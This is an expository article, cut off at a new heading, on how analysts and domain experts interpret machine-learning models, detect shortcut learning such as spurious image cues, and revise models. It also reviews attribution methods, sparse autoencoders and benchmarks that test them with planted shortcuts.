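# Interpreting Machine-Learning Models with Domain Experts and Revising Them from What Is Found

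## The loop from trained model to expert and back

Interpreting a machine-learning model means finding out what it relies on to make a prediction. In specialist fields, this usually takes two people. An analyst, most often a data scientist or machine-learning researcher, runs the interpretation methods. A domain expert, such as a physician or a plant biologist, knows whether what the model relies on is relevant to the problem, but need not know how the model works. The two work in a loop. The analyst puts the results into the expert's terms, the expert judges them, and the analyst then changes the training data or the model and tests whether the change had the intended effect.

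### How a high score can hide a shortcut

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has fitted to examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an X-ray, with a label, which is the answer the model should give, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". A feature is any property of the input that can affect the prediction, from a single pixel or a blood-pressure reading to the irregular border of a mole. To test the model, its developers hold some examples back from training and count how many of them it gets right. They normally split a single collection at random, so the test examples resemble the training examples even in ways nobody intended.

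Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the consequence on a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing on pictures that broke the arrangement, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the same arrangement would not show which rule the network had learned.

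Position is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason the task requires. Other authors use the terms confounders, spurious correlations or Clever Hans behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to reconcile these terms, distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which arises only when a model relies on that correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a model can classify bird photographs fairly well by background alone. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.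 Training reduces the error on the labels without constraining how the model does so, and the model therefore tends to learn a shortcut when it is simpler or less noisy than the proper evidence.

Nothing in the data indicates that the model shouldn't use the background. If the task were to sort the photographs by habitat, the background would be the right evidence to use, and the bird would be a distraction. Judging which evidence the model should use therefore requires someone who knows what the task is for, and in medicine or biology that person is the domain expert.

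*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists shortcuts in medical images, such as surgical markings on skin photographs, chest drains in X-rays and the make of an MRI scanner, along with cues too subtle for people to notice. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds the routines of particular hospitals. In plant biology, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a network on images of sugar-beet leaf discs, some healthy and some infected with a fungus. It reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) of 99%, although only about half of the infected samples showed visible symptoms. For the infected leaves, it relied on the agar, the nutrient jelly under the disc, which reflected light differently in the two groups. When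 the team replaced the background of the test images, accuracy fell to 81% or to 50% (chance level), depending on the replacement.

### Five steps and what passes between them

In an invented example, a veterinary clinic trains a model to detect hip arthritis in X-rays of dogs, and the model scores 97% on held-out images. An analyst finds that the predictions depend on a pale patch near the lower edge of the images. A radiologist recognises the patch as a sandbag, which the staff lay over a dog's legs only when they already suspect arthritis. The analyst edits the sandbags out of the images, retrains the model and tests it on images from another clinic, where the staff use a sandbag on every dog.

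The loop begins when the analyst applies an interpretation method to the model and gets an explanation. An explanation is any output that indicates what the model relies on, such as a score, plot, image or text. Here it is a heat map with a bright spot at the bottom. Every later step depends on the explanation being faithful, which means it is correct about what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible.

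Someone has to translate a bright spot into a claim before a veterinarian can agree or disagree with it. In the clinic, the radiologist supplied the name "sandbag"; elsewhere, the analyst or a language model proposes a name. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call this translation a critical bottleneck. They point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a list of influential pixels does not settle that. In the clinic's case, the translated claim is that the predicted risk rises when a sandbag is in the picture.

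The domain expert then judges the statement. The judgment is most useful when it includes a reason and a scope, since "ignore sandbags everywhere" and "this sandbag is irrelevant in this picture" lead to different changes. The analyst turns the judgment into a revision, which is any change to the data or the model made in response to an interpretation.

The last step in the loop is to test the revised model on data in which the shortcut does not predict the label. In the original test set, sandbags still predict arthritis, so a successful revision may even lower the score. A more sensible heat map is also weak evidence that the revision worked. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts in image data and tested whether training on human rationales changed the models' behaviour as well as their explanations. The result depended strongly on the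 training objective. Augmenting the data according to the rationales gave the clearest gains in robustness, up to 4.8 percentage points of average accuracy, when the shortcut could be separated from the relevant foreground.

Published schemes divide the work differently. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, describe three steps (explanation, feedback, update) and two roles, a model developer and a feedback provider. One person can fill both roles. For a classifier of medical records, though, the developers have little of the knowledge needed to give feedback, so they may bring in doctors as consultants. After deployment, end users can provide the feedback instead. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, name four modules: select an example, explain the prediction, obtain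 feedback, and revise the model. Neither scheme has a separate step for translation, and in Friedrich and colleagues' algorithm testing appears only in the stopping rule, which ends the loop when the model is "good enough" or the budget runs out.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Those four modules describe explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a form of training in which a person corrects the model's explanations as well as its predictions. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced it and distinguished three situations that can arise when a person sees a prediction together with its explanation:

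- **Right for the right reasons.** Prediction and explanation are both correct, and the person does nothing.
- **Wrong.** The prediction is incorrect, and the person supplies the correct label. Teso and Kersting take the explanation to be wrong as well and ask for no comment on it. This is a simplification, since a model can rely on the proper sign and still misjudge a borderline case.
- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The prediction is correct but the explanation points to something irrelevant. The person marks the parts that should not have counted.

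When a model predicts arthritis in an arthritic dog because of the sandbag in the X-ray, the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, and ordinary label correction cannot fix the model's reasoning. The radiologist agrees with the prediction, so the training data stay the same. Friedrich and colleagues point out that feedback on labels can correct a model only where its prediction is incorrect.

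A linear model with two features, the illustration that Schramowski and colleagues use, makes the difficulty exact. Let $x_1$ record the genuine sign, a narrowed joint, and $x_2$ the sandbag, each $+1$ if present and $-1$ if absent. The model computes the score

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b.$$

If the sandbag and the narrowed joint always occur together in the labelled examples, then $x_1 = x_2$ and the score reduces to $(w_1 + w_2)\,x_1 + b$. The weights $(1, 0)$, which use only the joint, and $(0, 1)$, which use only the sandbag, then give the same score on every example, so they make the same errors. Adding another thousand correctly labelled dogs of the same sort would not distinguish between them. Only a dog with a sandbag and a healthy hip, or with a narrowed joint and no sandbag, can do that.

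Real collections usually contain a few such exceptions, and correct labels on them are informative but may not be enough. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models with very many parameters may memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut for everything else. Active learning, in which the system chooses which examples a person labels, does not reliably reveal the problem either. It favours examples on which the model is uncertain, and a model with a strong shortcut can be both confident and correct.

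In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a person corrects the model's reason for a prediction. The analyst can turn that correction into altered training examples, as Teso and Kersting's algorithm CAIPI does, or into a penalty during training. Schramowski and colleagues state that this approach assumes both the explanations and the person's feedback are faithful. They concede that research on faithful explanations for deep networks is unfinished, and that scientific experts do not always know the reasons themselves.

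### Repairing the model or learning from it

An expert's ignorance matters most when an explanation is surprising. If the heat map had highlighted a muscle that no veterinarian connects with arthritis, the radiologist could not simply have called it wrong. The next step depends on the purpose of interpreting the model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model audit, in which a sceptical auditor checks the model against known facts or norms, from scientific inference, in which a scientist hopes to learn something from the model that nobody yet knows. Removing an unexplained cue may be the cautious choice when repairing a model, but when the goal is discovery, it would discard the result.

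Freiesleben and colleagues insist that auditing comes first, and their mathematics supports this. Under squared error, the best possible model returns $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome $Y$ among cases with the features $x$. Interpreting even a perfect model therefore reveals associations in the population the data came from, but not causes, unless further assumptions are made. In the clinic, the association between sandbags and arthritis is real, so a correct interpretation of a perfect model would include it as a finding.

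In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for discoveries in models already trained on abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory values. They split the models' internal activity into 4,285 features with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express such activity as many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They then tested each feature for association with 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years later. Of the 604,185 pairings, 4,463 passed a strict correction for multiple testing. These involved 397 features, which the team interpreted as clinical concepts. At a second site, with 17,224 patients, 74.3% of the associations replicated; at an out-of-state site, 54.7% of those from images and reports did. Nearly half of the imaging concepts were not consistently mentioned in the radiologists' reports, which makes them candidates for new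 discoveries. The concepts also included tubes and drains, which are common sources of shortcuts in models.

Replication at other hospitals rules out a quirk of one hospital but not a habit that hospitals share, so Holland and colleagues adjusted for measured confounders. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes the general objection that interpretability concerns the model, not the world. It cites work on a model of gene activity whose internal circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate others.

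### From a verdict to a change

Where the aim is repair, a verdict such as "ignore the sandbag" still leaves open what to change. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, sort the possibilities by the level of the feedback and by the part of training that the analyst alters. Domain-level feedback states something general about the task, for instance which region of an X-ray matters. Observation-level feedback concerns particular examples, as when a radiologist annotates individual scans. Training, for its part, selects parameters

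$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y; \theta),$$

which means that among all permitted settings $\Theta$ it looks for the one with the smallest total loss $L$, a measure of error, over the dataset $D$. The analyst can change $D$, $L$ or $\Theta$, and this gives six combinations.

| | Change the dataset $D$ | Change the loss $L$ | Change the parameter space $\Theta$ |
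|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain-level feedback** | The expert states that rotating an image should not alter the prediction; the analyst adds rotated copies. | A lawyer remarks that one factor has little importance for predicting reoffending; the analyst penalises sensitivity to it. | The expert inspects the weights of a simple, transparent model and edits them directly. |
| **Observation-level feedback** | The expert labels new cases on which the model is uncertain. | The expert states how costly an error would be on particular cases; the analyst weights the loss to match. | The expert adds a new measurement to each record, and a model with two inputs becomes a model with three. |

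Chen and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a single demand that can fit every column. A public official wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. The analyst can add or remove data points, penalise models that break this rule, or search only among models that obey it. Chen and colleagues leave open which option makes the best use of scarce expert time.

The table's rows are less clearly separated than its columns. For example, Chen and colleagues classify a lawyer's complaint that the dataset contains too few people from a minority group as observation-level feedback, though it sounds like a general remark. Many of the techniques in the table come from work that did not consider domain experts, so it shows what is technically possible better than it shows what is done in practice. An expert may also conclude that nobody should use a model for the task.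 Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but leave it out of the table.

### From e-mail filters to language models

The parts of the loop came together over about two decades. Interactive machine learning let users shape a model by supplying labels or examples and watching its behaviour change, but users had to guess at the model's logic, as Teso, Stammer and colleagues recount in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022). Explanatory debugging, which Kulesza and colleagues developed from about 2010, showed users that logic. Their program EluciDebug displayed the words that a simple e-mail classifier used and let people adjust the weight of each. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick out irrelevant words in the explanations of a text classifier, deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and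 Toni report that it generalised better after each of three rounds. Teso and Kersting extended this exchange of explanations and corrections to arbitrary classifiers in 2018. Schramowski and colleagues applied it to plant disease in 2020, and by 2022 Friedrich and colleagues had six methods of explanatory interactive learning (XIL) to compare.

With language models, experts moved from judging parts of the input to judging parts of the network. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), researchers examined a classifier that inferred people's professions from their biographies and partly relied on gender. They isolated 67 internal features behind its decisions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task and switched those off, which removed nearly all of the dependence on gender. The researchers judged the features themselves, which required no specialist knowledge. *SAEBench* (2025) then automated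 this judgement to score sparse autoencoders on how cleanly they separate concepts such as gender and profession. Orgad and colleagues also point to Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude's internal activity during a 2025 safety audit, but they say only a small fraction of the interpretability literature leads to demonstrated action.

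## Methods for reading a trained model

Interpretation methods differ in the access they require. Some only require running the model on new inputs, so they work even on a commercial product whose parameters are secret. Others require the model's parameters, its internal activity or the original training data. One family of models needs no separate interpretation method, because the analyst can plot the model itself.

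### Shape functions

A generalized additive model (GAM) makes a prediction by adding up separate functions, mostly one per input variable. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, write it as

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x_j).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability $p$ of "yes". The link function $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, usually the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve that shows how one variable raises or lowers the prediction. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from the intercept $\beta_0$ doesn't change any prediction, so software usually shifts each curve so that its average over the population is zero.

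Suppose the veterinary clinic predicts hip arthritis from dogs' records instead of X-rays, with $\beta_0 = -2$. A dog whose contributions are all zero then has a risk of 12%. For an 11-year-old dog that weighs 38 kg and takes long walks, the curves give $+1.2$ for age, $+0.5$ for weight and $-0.3$ for exercise. The total is $-0.6$, and the risk is $1/(1+e^{0.6})$, or about 35%. Without the weight term it would be 25%. For a dog whose other terms add up to $-4$, the same $+0.5$ raises the risk only from 1.8% to 2.9%.

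The curves are faithful explanations because they are the model. Chen, Tan and colleagues use a type of GAM called an explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from many small decision trees so that the curve can change sharply where the data do. The model can also include a few functions of two variables, which the analyst plots as heat maps.

A curve can still mislead someone who does not know which parts of it rest on data. In a pneumonia dataset, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, because clinicians tend to write it down when it is abnormal, and the missing values were entered as zero. Nobody had a recorded value between 38 and 125. The model filled the gap with a flat line that added 0.22 to the risk score of anyone with a normal heart rate, while a heart rate of zero had the lowest risk on the curve. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem, but it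 is obvious on a plot to anyone who knows what a normal heart rate is. Chen, Tan and colleagues corrected the curve by hand.

When two variables rise and fall together, their combined effect can be divided between their curves in many ways, as it can between the linear model's weights for the sandbag and the narrowed joint. The method also needs variables that are meaningful on their own, since a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for a single pixel of an X-ray.

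### Attributions for a single prediction

For images, sound and text, analysts more often compute attributions, which score each part of one input by its contribution to one prediction. One approach is to hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) cut a recording into segments of a tenth of a second and made 3,000 copies, each with random stretches silenced or replaced by noise. They ran the model on every copy, then fitted a simpler model, called a surrogate, to predict the original model's score from which segments were left intact. If the surrogate is linear, its weight for a segment is that segment's attribution.

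LIME, the best-known method of this kind, chooses the surrogate

$$\xi = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g).$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the surrogate $g$ departs from the model $f$ on the altered copies. The weighting $\pi$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates. The fitted surrogate describes the model only near this one input. A different dog's X-ray needs a new fit and may get quite different weights.

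Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, define a part's fair share of the score as the average change it makes when the parts of the input are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. Say the arthritis model gives a score of 0 when both the sandbag and the narrowed joint are hidden, 4 when only the sandbag is visible, 2 when only the joint is visible, and 5 when both are. The sandbag adds 4 if it is revealed first and 3 if second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The joint adds 2 if first and 1 if second, so its value is 1.5. The two values add up to the full score of 5. Twenty parts would have more than a million combinations of hidden and visible parts, so in practice software estimates the values. Kernel SHAP does this with a linear fit like LIME's, but it weights the copies of the input differently.

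An analyst who has the network's parameters can trace the score backwards instead. The plain gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Integrated gradients add up such gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives the basic rule that each neuron passes its relevance back in proportion to the inputs it received. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 6 that received inputs of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. Because each neuron passes back all of its relevance, the pixel scores sum to the output.

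Grad-CAM, which Schramowski and colleagues used on their sugar-beet images, stops at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer consists of many channels, each a coarse grid $A^k$ showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part:

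$$M = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The analyst sees a smooth blob, enlarged to the size of the image. A blob at the bottom of a dog's X-ray might cover the sandbag, the paws or both.

### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Different methods give different values for the sandbag. Averaging over both orders gave 3.5 for the sandbag and 1.5 for the joint. Hiding one part at a time from the complete image gives 3 and 1, and a LIME fit that puts almost no weight on the copy with both parts hidden gives similar values. If the score has levelled off, so that a slightly brighter sandbag would not change it, the gradient at the sandbag is near zero even though removing the bag would lower the score by 3 points. All of these figures are correct about the model, but they measure different things, and a heat map does not indicate which one is plotted.

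What replaces a hidden part also matters. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues found that noise worked better than silence on drum recordings, while silence worked better on three other sound-detection tasks. Integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot give any credit to a black pixel, because the pixel does not change along the path. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, showed that the way pixels are encoded as numbers can also affect an explanation. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark, then repeated the experiment with the encoding reversed so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures were the same and the networks performed about equally well. With the ordinary encoding, two variants of LRP both gave extra importance to the watermarked area. With the reversed encoding, one still did, but the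 other gave the area less importance than before.

Researchers have no definitive way to tell which method is best. A common check is to delete the parts of the input that a method ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues compared this with a timing check, which tests whether the attributions pick out the moments when each sound is known to occur. On the drum recordings, SHAP ranked best on the deletion check and worst on the timing check. The timing check can mislead because a model may need only the first instant of a drum hit, but the ranking did not change when they shortened the periods marked as drum hits to allow for this.

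### What a heat map leaves open

Even when the methods agree on a region, they do not identify which property of the region the model uses. Delzer and Bender worked with a network that had to classify ovarian follicles in microscope images as resting or growing. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so the network could use size as a shortcut. Because both properties occupy the same pixels, a heat map that highlights the follicle is compatible with either.

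*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that attribution can miss a model's sensitivity to changes that have no single location in an image, such as rescaling, shifts in position or a different colour profile, and that it cannot highlight something absent. The cat and dog networks illustrate the second problem. In one version of the data, Clark and colleagues put the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, always in the same place, so an empty corner was as good a clue to "cat" as a watermark was to "dog". But in images without the watermark, attribution gave that corner only about average importance.

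A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) helps show which property the model uses by sending relevance only through chosen channels of the network, which gives a separate heat map for each learned pattern. A counterfactual image, altered just enough to change the prediction, can show the property directly. The other methods compare whole examples or examine the network's internal activity.

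### Influential training examples

To trace a prediction back to the data, the analyst needs the training set as well as the model. Influence functions estimate how the loss on one test example would change if a given training example counted slightly more. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the estimate is

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

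where $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Roughly, a training example has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that matters for the test example. The analyst gets a ranked list of training images with their labels.

Domain experts can read such a list without training in machine learning. A radiologist who sees ten images of arthritic dogs, all with sandbags, may well notice the bags. But the dogs also share arthritis, and perhaps age and breed, and the ranking does not show which shared property made the images influential.

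### Concept directions and sparse autoencoder features

At each layer, a network represents an input as a long list of numbers, its activations, and a concept can correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. To find the direction for "sandbag", the analyst collects images with and without one, records the activations at some layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between them. If $h$ is the part of the network above that layer and $a$ the activations of an image, then

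$$S = \nabla_a h(a) \cdot v$$

measures how much the class score would rise if the activations moved a little towards "sandbag". The method TCAV reports the share of a class's images for which $S$ is positive. The result is a statement about a named concept and a whole class, which a domain expert can judge much more easily than a heat map.

Delzer and Bender add that the images with and without the concept should normally come from the same class. If all the sandbag images show arthritic dogs and all the others show healthy ones, the direction mixes sandbags with arthritis. A more basic limit is that somebody must first think of the concept and find examples of it.

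Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remove that requirement by finding directions automatically. An SAE takes the activations $x$ and computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $a$ is longer than $x$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ to match $x$ while a penalty keeps most entries of $a$ at zero. Each entry of $a$ is an SAE feature, and many features are active on inputs with something recognisable in common. Training does not label the features. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to label them, which is to give a language model ten phrases on which a feature is active and ten on which it is not, and ask it to propose a label. Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, produce a description in sentences instead of a list of features.

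Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features to search text for correlations that nobody had specified. To test this, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the planted combinations by looking for features that occurred together more often than chance but whose labels had little in common. A language model that read the texts directly found the combinations in only some of ten reshuffled runs. Searching the training data of the language model Tulu 3 with the same method led to a quirk the model had learned: mathematics questions in a particular format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct".

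Sifting the findings is laborious because the features form about two billion pairs, some labels are wrong, and a person has to read examples to decide which findings matter. In this work, the SAE also belonged to a separate model used only to read the text, so a correlation it finds describes the data, and someone still has to show that the trained model learned it. Even an SAE trained on the model under study shows only that a feature is active. To learn whether a prediction depends on that feature, the analyst has to switch it off and run the model again.

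### Clustering explanations to find a model's strategies

Most attribution methods explain one input at a time, so they reveal a shortcut only on the images it affects. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a well-known example from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It compares two classifiers with excellent test accuracy. For horse pictures, the heat maps of a deep neural network covered the horse and rider, while those of a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's source tag. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

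Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered the pictures. Removing the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". However, a deep network that Schramowski and colleagues trained on five classes from the same collection also learned to rely on the tag.

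To avoid inspecting thousands of heat maps by eye, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped them with a procedure they named spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. The analyst computes an LRP heat map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps and links each to its most similar neighbours. One way to set the strength of the link between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

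which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links then give each map a few coordinates, in which strongly linked maps lie close together. Large gaps between the eigenvalues suggest distinct groups. The analyst opens some images from each group and works out what they share.

For the horse pictures, the procedure found four strategies: the horse with its rider, the source tag in upright pictures, the source tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also exposed a shortcut in the deep network that the team had missed when going through the heat maps by hand. The software had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the kind of padding strongly affected its output.

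Delzer and Bender had much less success under harder conditions. They used datasets of about a thousand images in which the shortcut was nearly always present, so some groups of exceptions contained only ten images. Clustering separated the groups almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, but it gave no usable grouping for four of the nine dataset versions. Automatic clustering hardly ever worked, and the team had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have done the same.

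Some of Delzer and Bender's failures look more useful to an analyst who is searching for unexpected shortcuts. In a set of tissue images, the clusters were grouped by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. In a set of portraits sorted by hair colour, they were grouped by background. Delzer and Bender counted the bar and the background as distractions because they were looking for a particular shortcut, but both may be shortcuts too.

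Newer work tries to make the summary easier to judge. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* argues that clustering provides no statistical test over the whole dataset. Its method divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of different models. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the audio segments behind a classifier's decisions, caption them with several audio-language models and use a language model to identify recurring concepts. A person then checks a short list of words instead of a plot.

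### Tests with planted shortcuts

Someone noticed the horse tag by chance. To measure how often people notice such shortcuts, researchers plant one in the training data, so that they know the correct explanation in advance. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The attribution methods highlighted the background. Their maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to the pattern expected of a model that used only the background, where 1 means the images are identical.

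These maps helped people less than would be expected from the scores. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each one for sale. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants saw that the maps for the second model highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some recommended it anyway. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. The maps for mislabelled training images looked much the same as those from a correctly trained model, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

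Those maps came from images that contained the shortcut. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that such tests leave out the hardest part of the job, which is choosing which images to inspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore tested what happens when the analyst does not suspect a shortcut. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

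When a hand X-ray contained the tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against the ideal map. They also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the model relied on it. None reliably revealed the blur. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them explicitly, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur.

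The study then gave 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, the same kind of rating task with dog breeds. Some had been warned about possible shortcuts and others had not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
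| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the defective model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating by a point, which suggests unease but would not have stopped anyone from using it. Influential examples made people equally lukewarm about both models. The participants were not specialists judging images from their own field, and a radiologist might have suspected a hospital tag sooner.

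Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures in this study were hard to interpret. One of them compares sound and defective models' explanations of images without the shortcut, where high similarity means that nothing would alert the analyst to the defect. In their toy example, ideal heat maps scored 0.991 on this measure and pure noise scored 0.996. As an alternative test, they trained 100 models with each planted shortcut and 100 without it on images of simple shapes, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations alone. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time. Given heat maps of shortcut-free images from the affected class, it was still right 84% to 90% of the time.

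So the explanations contain information about shortcuts that are absent from the picture, but Cardozo and colleagues found that people often cannot see this information. Their classifier does not solve the analyst's problem either, because training it requires many models already known to have the shortcut.

The most damaging result since then concerns visible shortcuts. Clark and colleagues compared networks trained on images with a watermark mostly on dogs, equally often on cats and dogs, or not at all. The first group clearly relied on the watermark, since their score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it no longer indicated the class. Attributions that reflect what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark the most importance in that group, but all five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in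 all three groups. Whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training or merely common explained 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no model, produced similar maps.

Clark and colleagues tested a single network architecture with default settings. They also discarded the sign of the attributions, so their measure ignores whether the watermark counted for "dog" or for "cat", and signed maps might have separated the networks better. Still, their experiment shows that an attribution map highlighting a suspected shortcut does not confirm that the network relies on it. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), published eight months later, nonetheless describes detecting shortcuts by attribution as "well established". Its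 own watermark experiment does not test that claim, because it supplies a mask of the watermark's location.

The negative finding of 2022 has held up for human readers looking for shortcuts they don't already suspect. When they do suspect a shortcut, a heat map is a reason to run an experiment. The horse tag example survives the new objection because Lapuschkin and colleagues had both a heat map and an experiment, in which they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari and the model classified it as a horse.

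## How experts name what a model has learned

A faithful explanation can still mean nothing to the specialist who has to judge it. Suppose the model that predicts hip arthritis from dogs' records attributes a high risk mainly to "x12 = 1.33". A veterinarian can't agree or disagree until someone works out that x12 is the dog's age, in standard deviations above the average. If the clinic's dogs average 7 years with a standard deviation of 3, this dog is 11. Images have no named variables to go back to, because a network's input is a grid of pixel values and its internal features have no names.

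A neural network extracts its own patterns from the data, and somebody has to name them afterwards. Older medical software did not need this step. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a program for screening mammograms that US regulators approved in 1998. Its developers had programmed it to detect two signs that radiologists already looked for: clusters of at least three bright spots, which suggest calcium deposits, and line segments radiating from a common point, which suggest a mass.

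### Variables in the language of the field

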